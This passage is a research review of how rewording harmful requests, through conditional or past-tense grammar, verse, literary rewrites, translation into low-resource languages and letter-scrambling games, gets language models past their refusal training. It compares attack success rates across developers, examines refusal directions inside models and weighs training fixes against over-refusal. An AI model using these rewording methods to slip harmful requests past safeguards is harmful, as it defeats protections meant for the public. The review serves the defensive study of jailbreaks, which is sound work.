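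The 100% result is less surprising because the team favoured features that raise the refusal signal and chose a strength that pushed the signal past its usual level for refusals. The random features did not have to meet either condition, so the comparison shows that feature 3347 feeds into refusal, but not that grammar does so more than other properties of a prompt. A stricter control would use features that raise the signal equally but are unrelated to phrasing.

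The feature may also not be purely grammatical. Seven of the nine features in the paper's list turned more than 90% of the harmful answers into refusals. Two of those seven have labels about phrases with "how to", which are common in questions as well as commands. The Qwen and Llama features have labels about instructions and guidance. These labels suggest that the models may respond to a recognisable request for instructions rather than to the imperative itself. Klerings and colleagues treat the labels as rough descriptions because a language model wrote them.

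### How harm and form combine

Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a soft AND-gate, meaning that a model normally refuses only when a request has both a harmful meaning and a familiar form. A simple sum can behave this way. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the model refuses when the total exceeds 4.

| Request | Harm signal | Form signal | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
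| Harmful command | 3 | 2 | 5 | Refused |
| Same request in the conditional | 3 | 0 | 3 | Answered |
| Harmless command that looks harmful | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | Refused |
| Same request in the conditional | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Answered |
| Everyday command | 0 | 2 | 2 | Answered |
| Extremely harmful request in the conditional | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refused |

This matches several observations. Gemma 2 2B refused harmless requests that looked suspicious more often when they were phrased as commands than as conditionals, while three other models almost never refused everyday commands. Strengthening the form signal made Gemma refuse every harmful request it had previously answered, but only about half of the harmless ones. This would be expected if the harmless requests started further from the threshold.

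The paper's results don't support its conclusion that syntax is a necessary condition for refusal. Gemma still refused 76 of 100 harmful requests phrased in the conditional, and 98 of 100 phrased as statements rather than commands. A familiar form makes refusal more likely, but a model can refuse without it if the harm is obvious enough.

The poetry study by Sorokoletova and colleagues partly fits this account, because Qwen3-14B's attention patterns distinguished verse from prose almost perfectly but were poor predictors of whether the reply would be safe. Nobody has run an equivalent steering experiment for poetic style or tone of voice.

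### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues favour the explanation that models learn to link refusal with commands because commands dominate post-training. The table shows the share of English prompts ending in a command at each training stage of the three model families they examined.

| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
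| Olmo 3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | – |
| Tulu 3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

The Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models already refused some grammatical forms more than others after supervised fine-tuning, so the data from this first stage of post-training is a plausible source of the gap. Later stages widened the gap for some forms and narrowed it for others. In the team's experiment, retraining with more varied safety prompts made refusals less dependent on grammar, which supports this explanation.

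The share of commands in a model's fine-tuning data doesn't predict how vulnerable the model will be. Apertus had the smallest share, yet Apertus 8B had the largest gap between commands and conditionals of all 16 models tested. Other properties of the data probably matter too, but three families that differ in many other ways are too few for a firm conclusion. The count covered only mood and voice, so it doesn't measure how often conditionals or nominalised phrases appeared among the refused requests.

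Chance also affects which wordings a model refuses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to small models from separate pretraining runs. Even when the pretraining data were identical, the models differed noticeably in which jailbreak prompts they failed to refuse. The make-up of the data may therefore better explain why models are generally weak against unfamiliar forms than why one model fails on a particular sentence.

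### Do languages share a refusal direction?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a model mostly doesn't need a separate refusal mechanism for each language, even though translation changes every word of a request. They machine-translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 languages and used that team's method to calculate refusal directions.

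Removing the English direction made models stop refusing in the other languages too. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and the models often did not refuse 90% or more of harmful requests in every language. With the English direction added instead, Gemma 2 9B refused every harmful request in most languages. In Yoruba, the share it did not refuse fell from 58% to 28%.

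The directions were also nearly parallel across languages. Wang and colleagues argue that translated requests get past this shared refusal mechanism because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which weakens the signal that reaches the mechanism. In their plots, harmful requests that got through lay between the harmless ones and the refused ones.

They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form tight clusters far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. The table compares these scores with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B.

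| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |

English has the clearest separation and the fewest failures, as the explanation predicts. But Yoruba has a higher separation score than German and more than twenty times as many failures. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to tightly packed clusters that are still close together. If they are right, the score is a poor measure of how far apart the clusters are, which is what the explanation says matters. Measuring the distance between the clusters along the refusal direction would test the explanation more directly.

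### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse, before and after Ivanova removed a direction calculated from each language.

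| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 88 | 92 |
| English | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Belarusian | 93 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Bashkir | 6 | 44 | 72 | 85 |
| Tajik | 33 | 72 | 89 | 92 |

The English and Belarusian directions had large effects on requests in both languages. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model refused so little to begin with that there was hardly any room for an increase. Ivanova corrected for this by calculating how much of the remaining room each intervention used:

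Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For Tajik requests, the English direction raised the rate from 0.920 to 0.991. This is a rise of 0.071 out of a possible 0.080, so Δ is about 0.89. Removing the Tajik direction made no difference to Tajik requests, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often.

Ivanova concludes that directions from the two languages with the fewest refusals don't reliably control refusals in any language. This is mostly true of the Bashkir direction, but removing the Tajik direction raised the rate for Belarusian requests from 25% to 72%, about 63% of the possible increase. The Tajik direction evidently contains part of the shared refusal signal, even though it has no effect on Tajik requests.

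The directions may be weak partly because of how they were calculated. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones isolates refusal only if the model refuses many of the harmful ones. If it refuses about one in ten, the result will mostly reflect other differences between the prompts. The refusal mechanism was still available in both languages, since adding the English direction raised the share of requests refused from 12% to 59% in Bashkir and from 8% to 57% in Tajik.

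Ivanova calculated the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The two were more similar at layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was most similar to the English one at earlier layers, around 20 to 25. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore understate how similar they are across languages.

The study covers one model. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the three languages themselves. Like Wang and colleagues, Ivanova counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the 92% in Tajik may be confused replies rather than harmful help.

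### Unrecognised harm and unused harm signals

When a model doesn't refuse a translated harmful request, it may have failed to represent the harm, or it may have represented the harm but still not refused. Ifebi and colleagues tried to tell these failures apart for requests in Minionese. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from their harmless counterparts in each language, and measured how far the activations extended along an English refusal direction.

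The probes' performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the three better-resourced language tiers, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on, even in languages where the models rarely refused. The models apparently represented the harm, but the refusal signal stayed below the threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUC fell towards 0.5 in the late layers, which suggests that the models no longer represented the harm well there.

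Most combinations of language and layer were what the paper calls "mixed", with some harm signal but too little refusal signal. A few in the lowest tier lacked a usable harm signal. The models never had an adequate harm signal and then suppressed the refusal. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that these jailbreaks leave the refusal mechanism intact but deprive it of input.

One proposed explanation is geometric. The directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in other languages were about 40° to 65° from the English ones in the top tier of languages, and 85° to 90° in the lowest. Directions at 90° have nothing in common, so a harm signal in Zulu would add little to a refusal signal based on English.

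However, the angles are hard to interpret. Models refuse reliably in German and French despite angles of 40° or more. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate a few hundred prompts equally well, so probes for two languages may have different directions even when the model represents harm the same way in both. Wang and colleagues computed their nearly parallel directions from averages, which this problem affects less.

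Another difficulty is that the main probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found that models encode refusal rather than harm. The number of failures in each category also depends partly on the 0.95 threshold, which the researchers chose. Ifebi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, because they didn't change any activations to see whether refusals returned.

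Their explanations for other changes of form are even more tentative. They suggest that transliteration destroys the harm signal and that code-switching makes it harder for the model to identify the input language. But the main geometric results are for plain translation, and nobody has tested the explanation for code-switching.

Bin Safi's experiment supports the distinction more directly. Gemma 3 4B refused far more requests written in ITRANS after converting them into Hindi script.

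### Where the accounts agree, and what is missing for closed models

The studies of grammar and of language both find that the problem arises before the refusal mechanism. In both cases, strengthening the signal along the refusal direction restores many refusals. Both also support the explanation called mismatched generalisation, in which models learned when to refuse mainly from familiar kinds of prompts.

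Klerings and colleagues found the harm signal about equally strong in all grammatical forms of English, but it seems to fade in the lowest-resource languages. More varied phrasing in the safety data could therefore help a model refuse harmful requests that have been grammatically rephrased, but a model that barely understands Zulu would first have to learn the language better.

The grammar experiments were all in English, and no study has varied both grammar and language. Researchers could write each request in several forms in each of several languages, then measure the harm signal at the end of the message and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. This would show whether an unfamiliar form and an unfamiliar language weaken the same signal, and whether their effects add up.

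There is almost no direct evidence of why wording affects refusals in large closed models. Outside researchers can't read or change the activations of GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and they don't know what data the companies used for refusal training. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative because they couldn't confirm that the model had trained on the sentence patterns they tested. The effect of the past tense on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 shows that wording can matter in such models, but not which internal signal it changes.

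The reasoning summaries of o1-preview and o1-mini often described a past-tense request as potentially harmful before the model answered it anyway. This suggests that the model detected the harm but did not refuse, though a written summary may not reflect the computation that determined the reply. A model that reasons before answering also has more chances to reconsider a request, so a direction measured at the end of the prompt may predict its final decision less well. The companies running these models could check this by measuring both the harmfulness and refusal signals throughout the reasoning.

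## Do these attacks transfer from one model to another?

Rephrased requests often work on models from several developers, but some models resist them far better than others. In late 2025, the same harmful requests, rewritten as poems, got unsafe replies from DeepSeek's models 72% of the time and from Anthropic's models 5%. A model's developer predicted its resistance better than its size did. Nobody outside the companies appears to have published comparable tests of the leading models of autumn 2026.

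### Two meanings of transfer

Sometimes a single prompt, such as a request rewritten as a couplet, works on many models. In other cases only the kind of rewriting transfers, and each model needs its own couplet. People can share prompts that work on many models, but developers can also collect and block them. Blocking known prompts helps much less if an attacker can write new ones in the same style.

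Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study tests whether past-tense rewriting in general transfers between models. It counts a request as successful if any of twenty rewrites works, so different wordings may have succeeded on different models. Klerings and colleagues instead sent the same grammatical rewrites to all 16 models they tested. Bisconti and colleagues also used fixed poems, and Galisai and colleagues used fixed prompts for their humanities benchmark, without adapting them to particular models.

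Even with fixed prompts, similar success rates on two models don't prove that the same prompts worked on both. If a set of prompts succeeds at rate a on one model and rate b on another, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share that works on both ≤ min(a, b)

DeepSeek V3.1 gave unsafe replies to 76.7% of the converted poems and Magistral Medium to 77.2%, so at least 53.9% of the poems worked on both. GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to 6.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 9.7%, so anywhere from none to 6.1% of the poems could have worked on both. The paper doesn't report the overlap for any pair of models.

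Its results for the 20 handwritten poems are more direct evidence that single prompts transfer. The two most successful poems, both about cyberattacks, each worked on 21 of the 25 models, and the least successful worked on six. These figures may overstate how well a typical poem transfers if the team kept only its best ones.

Individual prompts probably transfer less reliably than the general weakness to rephrasing, since even identically trained models failed on different prompts in tests by Chang, Kuo and colleagues.

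### How the developers compare

The table gives average success rates as percentages. The first two columns of figures come from the poetry study. The last column averages the humanities benchmark's results for each developer's models, most of which are newer.

| Developer | Prose prompts | Converted poems | Humanities rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | 42.0 |
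| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | 65.7 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | 62.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 | 42.0 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | 75.0 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | 73.6 |

A model that refuses plainly worded requests may still answer rewritten ones. Qwen3 Max gave unsafe replies to 2.9% of the prose prompts but to 55.4% of the poems, while GPT-5-mini's rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.7%. On the humanities benchmark, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the largest increase, 72.5 percentage points from a rate below 2%.

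A developer's average can combine very different models. OpenAI's 42% on the humanities benchmark covers GPT-5.4 Mini (22.5%), GPT-5.4 (30.2%) and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B (55.6%) and GPT-OSS-20B (59.5%). The two GPT-OSS models also raised OpenAI's average on the poems, where its three GPT-5 models alone averaged 3.8%, slightly below Anthropic's 5.2%. Qwen's models ranged from 29.3% to 63.8% on the humanities benchmark, so a model's developer does not reliably predict its result there.

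DeepSeek's position in the table probably isn't due to DeepSeek-R1 having written the converted poems, because the handwritten poems succeeded in 85% to 95% of attempts against DeepSeek's models.

Bisconti and colleagues state that proprietary models had no systematic advantage over open-weight ones on the handwritten poems. But in their own data, the poems succeeded on average 49% of the time against the 13 proprietary models and 76% against the 12 open-weight ones. The whole difference comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The other seven proprietary models also averaged 76%, so keeping a model's weights private evidently doesn't make it resistant.

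The figures also don't isolate the effect of refusal training, because both teams used the companies' standard interfaces with default safety settings, and a separate filter may have blocked some replies. Filtering might explain one result from the humanities benchmark. Prompts about weapons of mass destruction succeeded 57% of the time across all models, more often than prompts in the other main risk groups, but never on Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 still gave unsafe replies to 35% of the prompts about financial advice. If it were simply better at recognising harm in obscure texts, its results should have been more even. Stricter training on weapons could also explain the difference.

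### Is any of these attacks universal?

The title of the poetry study calls verse a universal jailbreak. In their later paper on cyberpunk tales, Bisconti and colleagues define a universal attack as one that has more than trivial success on every model family tested, without being adapted to individual models. By this definition, an attack can be universal even if some models in a family resist it.

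GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most of the poems. GPT-5-nano gave no unsafe replies to the 20 handwritten poems. On the larger set of 1,200 requests, its unsafe replies rose from about 10 (0.8%) in prose to 18 (1.5%) in verse, which could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies to two of the handwritten poems, but on the larger set its unsafe replies fell from about 27 (2.3%) in prose to seven (0.6%) in verse, so verse seems to have made this model safer. At most seven of the 1,200 converted poems could therefore have worked on every model.

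The same two models did worse on the other literary attacks. The table gives success rates as percentages for GPT-5-nano and for five models that appear in all three studies.

| Model | Converted poems | Tales | Humanities rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 33 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.5 | 38 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.9 | 57 | 55.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.3 | 77 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4 | 88 | 63.6 |
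| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6 | 94 | 61.5 |

The tales fit the definition much better than the poems, since they succeeded at least 33% of the time on every model. But the tales also give the model a task, so they are not purely form-based. The strongest candidate among purely form-based attacks is the conditional, which raised success rates on every model that Klerings and colleagues tested, though all of them were open-weight.

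The six models rank in the same order on poems and tales, and in almost the same order on the humanities rewrites. A model that resists one literary attack therefore seems more likely to resist another. The full results include exceptions, such as DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, which did much worse than Llama 4 Scout on the poems (71.9% against 49.6%) but better on the tales (70% against 94%).

A model that resists literary rewrites may not resist other changes of form, and vice versa. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks as of February 2026. It gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of the requests in African languages tested by Akinode and colleagues, but unsafe replies to 73.2% of the humanities rewrites. The gap is very large, although the two studies used different requests and judges, and the rewrites came with extra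 tasks.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refused poems more often than larger ones from the same developer. This is true of the GPT-5 family, where the converted poems got about 18 unsafe replies from GPT-5-nano, 45 from GPT-5-mini and 74 from GPT-5, differences too large to be due to chance. Most other families don't fit the pattern. The table lists each family's models from smallest to largest, using model names to determine the order where companies don't publish sizes.

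| Family | Converted poems (%) | Humanities rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | nano 1.5, mini 3.7, full 6.1 | mini 22.5, full 30.2 |
| Claude | Haiku 0.6, Sonnet 9.7, Opus 5.5 | Haiku 25.5, Sonnet 9.2, Opus 15.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B 23.3, 120B 8.9 | 20B 59.5, 120B 55.6 |
| Llama 4 | Scout 49.6, Maverick 43.4 | Scout 61.5, Maverick 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 | Flash-Lite 64.8, Flash 65.8, Pro 66.7 | Flash-Lite 77.5, Pro 73.2 |
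| Mistral | Small 65.5, Large 69.4 | Small 65.2, Large 79.8 |

On the poems, the larger GPT-OSS and Llama models were safer than the smaller ones, and Gemini's attack success rate hardly changed with size. Grok 4 Fast had a slightly higher rate than Grok 4 on the converted poems and a clearly higher one on the handwritten poems, although the paper lists Grok as another family in which the smaller model did better. Claude Haiku was the safest Claude model on the poems and the least safe on the humanities rewrites, but the Haiku model tested on the rewrites was a generation older than the other two Claude models.

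Model size also had little effect on how well the tales worked. Their average success rate was 66% on small models and about 72% on both medium and large ones. In the grammar tests, the gap between commands and conditionals widened with size in only three of the eight model families, which doesn't suggest a general trend. Long and colleagues found a large effect with language games, where the bigger Llama model was much more vulnerable, but those requests are harder to read.

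### Why do some models resist?

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may resist jailbreaks written as poetry because they have difficulty with metaphor or because they refuse any unusual text.

Mistral Small 3.2 is evidence against the first explanation. It has only 24 billion parameters but gave unsafe replies to 65% of the converted poems, so a fairly small model can understand them. GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 are unlikely to be so much worse at reading verse that this explains their rates of about 1%.

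The published rates don't distinguish models that failed to recognize the request from models that declined to answer it, because a reply can count as safe without being a refusal. One of the paper's examples of a safe reply says that the poem describes a complex process metaphorically and then makes a few general remarks. A model might write this in either case.

If small models refuse poems because verse looks strange, they should also refuse harmless poems. The drop in unsafe replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 would fit this explanation, but the study included no harmless poems. Testing some, such as the team's own sample about baking a cake, would help to separate the possible causes. A model that can't understand the poem would give an irrelevant answer, an overcautious model would refuse, and a model that recognises harm in verse would explain how to bake the cake.

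Differences in safety training are a better explanation for the gaps between developers. All the GPT-5 and Claude models gave unsafe replies to fewer than 10% of the converted poems, while every DeepSeek, Google and Mistral model did so for more than 64%. These groups include both small and large models, so neither reading ability nor caution due to small size easily explains the gaps.

Outsiders can't identify what the successful developers did differently, because the companies don't publish enough about their training data and filters. OpenAI's safe-completion training should make the style of a request matter less, but Anthropic's models did about as well as OpenAI's on the poems, and GPT-5.4 still gave unsafe replies to 30% of the humanities rewrites.

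To explain why an attack might transfer, Bisconti and colleagues also cite a hypothesis that neural networks converge on similar internal structures even when developers train them separately, which could give them the same weaknesses. A simpler possibility is that developers teach refusal with similar, plainly worded requests. Neither idea explains by itself why the same poems worked on one developer's models about 14 times as often as on another's.

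### What is known about the models of autumn 2026?

The studies of individual forms of rephrasing tested only models much older than Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The table lists some of the newest models tested in the main studies of each form.

| Change of form | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Past and future tense | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Conditional, passive and nominalised requests | Open-weight models such as Olmo 3.1 32B |
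| Verse | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Literary or scholarly style with an added task | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Translation into African languages | GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

For newer models, most of the available evidence comes from the companies' own reports, which usually cover jailbreaks in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of test that roughly match the two meanings of transfer. Both test the model without the filters that protect it in normal use.

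The first test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote them to get past earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often. OpenAI acknowledges that lower rates are to be expected for the older models, because the prompts targeted earlier models. The comparison shows that old jailbreaks transfer poorly to Astra, but it can exaggerate how much harder Astra is to jailbreak with new ones.

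The second test is fairer in this respect because the attackers talk to each model over several messages and adjust to its replies. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, or 1 − ASR@n.

Astra also resisted attacks better than earlier models here, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in its training. This is some evidence that its resistance extends beyond familiar prompts. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

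Neither test separates prompts by grammar, style or language, so a high overall score could hide a weakness to one form of rephrasing. The results are also for GPT-6 Astra, not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's reports cover models closely related to its current ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless replies to single harmful requests at a high rate and refused few harmless requests. The model handled harmful requests better in Anthropic's app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Tests run through the API, such as the poetry study and the humanities benchmark, may therefore overstate the risk in the app.

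Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate on the humanities benchmark, at 9.2%. According to Anthropic, its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, is more robust to misuse, but it also refuses more harmless requests in coding tasks related to cybersecurity. If rewritten prompts succeeded less often against Sonnet 5, the same extra caution could be the reason, so any test of it would also need harmless prompts in the same style.

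Comparing current models is also harder because companies sell the same model with different protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. If a rephrased request failed on Fable but worked on Mythos, the difference would come from those safeguards, not from what the underlying model had learned about refusing.

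Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card reports that multilingual safety changed by less than one percentage point from the previous model. Because this figure combines several languages and measures only the change, it doesn't show whether the model is safe in every language or still much less safe in Swahili than in English.

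## Can training make refusals follow meaning?

Training can teach a model to refuse a kind of rewording it used to answer, sometimes with only a few hundred examples. But the refusals carry over only partly to forms that weren't in the examples, and the training often makes the model refuse more requests that are harmless. Consistency training, which teaches a model to treat an altered prompt as it treats the plain one, has stopped most of the role-play jailbreaks in some tests. The two main studies of this method did not test changes of grammar or language.

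### Adding the missing form

The most direct remedy is to include reworded requests in the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired each of 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors with the same one-line refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests.

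Every run used the same number of refusals but a different number of ordinary conversations, from about 19,300 when refusals made up 2% of the data to about 900 when they made up 30%. The table gives ASR@20 for past-tense requests and the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused, both as percentages.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Past-tense ASR, stricter judge | Over-refusal |
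|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74 | 47 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 61 |

The attack success rate first fell by 50 points, to 24%, while over-refusal rose by only 3 points. Reducing the success rate to zero raised over-refusal by another 16 points. Larger shares of refusals in the training data made the model less useful without making it noticeably safer.

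Training can make past-tense jailbreaks succeed less often by strengthening the refusal signal only for harmful past-tense questions, which leaves harmless requests unaffected. It can also lower the threshold for refusing, so that the model refuses both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refuses 61% of harmless requests has mostly become more reluctant to answer rather than better at recognising harm.

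The version with 2% refusals still compares well with Llama 3 8B, which had a success rate of 27% and refused 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data would improve the trade-off further.

The test used only 50 requests, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Its harmless requests were commands, so the over-refusal figures don't show how the model treats harmless questions about the past. A model that had learned to refuse questions because they are in the past tense might refuse to explain how people baked bread, and these figures wouldn't reveal it.

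### Training on eight grammatical forms

An attacker who finds the past tense blocked can switch to the conditional, so Klerings and colleagues tried training on many forms at once. They fine-tuned the base model of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of Tulu 3's instruction data. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters.

One run had no safety examples, another had harmful commands paired with refusals, and a third had safety prompts rewritten in varied forms. Safety examples made up 1% of the data in the second and third runs, instead of the usual 10%, because this kind of fine-tuning causes more over-refusal when no preference training follows it. The table gives ASR@10 as a percentage.

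| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Harmful commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalised phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Compared with training on commands only, training on varied examples cut the average success rate over the eight forms from about 41% to 12%. The rate for conditionals fell from 85% to 8%, but the rate for plain commands rose from zero to 23%. The paper's summary reports a fall in the worst-case rate from 85% to 8%, but that is the change for conditionals. The worst rate after the varied training was 23%, for plain commands.

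Klerings and colleagues give two likely reasons for the rise. Spreading the safety examples over several forms left fewer examples of refused commands, while most of the ordinary data still consisted of commands the model should obey. They suspect the effect would shrink with the full data set. Another option would be to keep all the refused commands and add examples in the other forms.

Refused commands widened the gap, but they can't have created all of it. The model trained without safety examples already gave harmful answers to 90% of conditionals and 38% of commands.

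Training on the varied examples hardly changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. But the paper doesn't report an over-refusal rate for these models, so it is unclear how many harmless conditionals they would also refuse.

Klerings and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that training data cause the weakness, not as a finished remedy. Every data set has some bias, and nobody can list all the irrelevant features that a model might link to refusal. The researchers suggest teaching safe behaviour earlier in training, or restricting which internal signals can cause a refusal, although the restriction would also require identifying the irrelevant signals.

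### Keeping refusals when a model learns a style

A chat model can also lose some of its refusals when a company later fine-tunes it for a particular job, such as drafting legal documents. Xiao and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer harmful requests. The increase was largest when those requests asked for the same style as the fine-tuning data, such as a list or a poem. Data with varied styles weakened refusals the least.

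The proposed remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples in the style the model is learning. The table shows how training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 instructions in one style changed the success rate of harmful requests in that style, in percentage points.

| Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
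| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style made a large difference for poems but almost none for lists. Fifty examples were probably enough because the model could already refuse and only had to keep doing so in the new style. Another method, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a reply, also kept jailbreak success rates on this model from rising by more than a point, but the model didn't learn to write poems as well.

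Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle also helps with styles left out of training. But their styles are instructions about the reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method protects against a request that is itself in verse. They measured usefulness on ordinary instructions, which rarely reveal over-refusal because few look harmful.

### Safety training in more languages

Deng and colleagues applied the same idea to languages. They had a model generate safety examples, translated them into several languages and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on them. The fine-tuned model gave substantially fewer unsafe answers. Shen and colleagues, however, found that safety training worked in high-resource languages but brought little improvement in low-resource ones, which fits their view that the problem begins in pretraining.

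Later work suggests that developers may not need separate examples for every language. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite a 2024 finding by Dang and colleagues that preference training in English carries over to other languages, and a similar finding by Li, Yong and Bach about training models to avoid toxic text. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that models represent an idea similarly across languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. If so, refusals would carry over to a translated request more easily than to one reworded in the past tense.

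This explanation fits well-resourced languages better than low-resource ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all harmful requests in German but few in Yoruba. Probes trained by Klerings and colleagues detected harm about equally well in every tense, so differences in how models represent tense don't seem to hide the harm.

### Do refusals carry over to forms outside the training data?

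In the model that Klerings and colleagues trained only on harmful commands, refusals carried over to other grammatical forms, though very unevenly. Compared with the model that had no safety examples, the attack success rate fell by 22 points for statements, 31 for present-tense questions and 28 for past-tense questions, but by only 5 for conditionals.

No comparable result exists for the model trained on varied forms, because its training and test requests came from the same set of rewriting instructions. A better test would train the model on seven of the eight forms and measure how often it refuses requests in the eighth, such as the nominalised phrase.

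Long and colleagues ran a test of this kind with eight language games of their own. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on one game at a time, using 300 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 810 ordinary questions with answers, all disguised in the same way. The table shows the range of success rates, in percent, for each type of game.

| Type of game | Before training | After training on the same game | After training on another game |
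|---|---|---|---|
| Added characters (three games) | 66–95 | 2–4 | 26–51 |
| Rearranged letters (three games) | 51–84 | 3–8 | 23–53 |
| Replaced vowels | 55–60 | 2 | 65–72 |
| Lookalike symbols | 22–25 | 1 | 68–75 |

Training a model on one game almost eliminated successful jailbreaks with that game. Long and colleagues conclude that the protection is largely confined to the training format. But their figures suggest that it sometimes carries over to other games, because success rates for five of the eight games were at least a third lower than before training when the model had trained on a different game.

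With lookalike symbols, however, training on another game roughly tripled the attack's success rate. One guess is that the disguised questions and answers taught the model to read and use altered text in general, but it learned to refuse only in the game it was trained on.

Training on more games did not solve the problem. After training on seven games, the model still gave harmful answers to 76% of requests in the eighth, compared with 42% to 51% after training on any one of the seven.

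Even small variations could undo the protection. In the eighth game, the letters of each word are separated by "-a-", so "oven" becomes "o-a-v-a-e-a-n". Against a model trained on this game, the attack succeeded 2% of the time. When the researchers replaced "-a-" with other short strings, it succeeded between 75% and 98% of the time.

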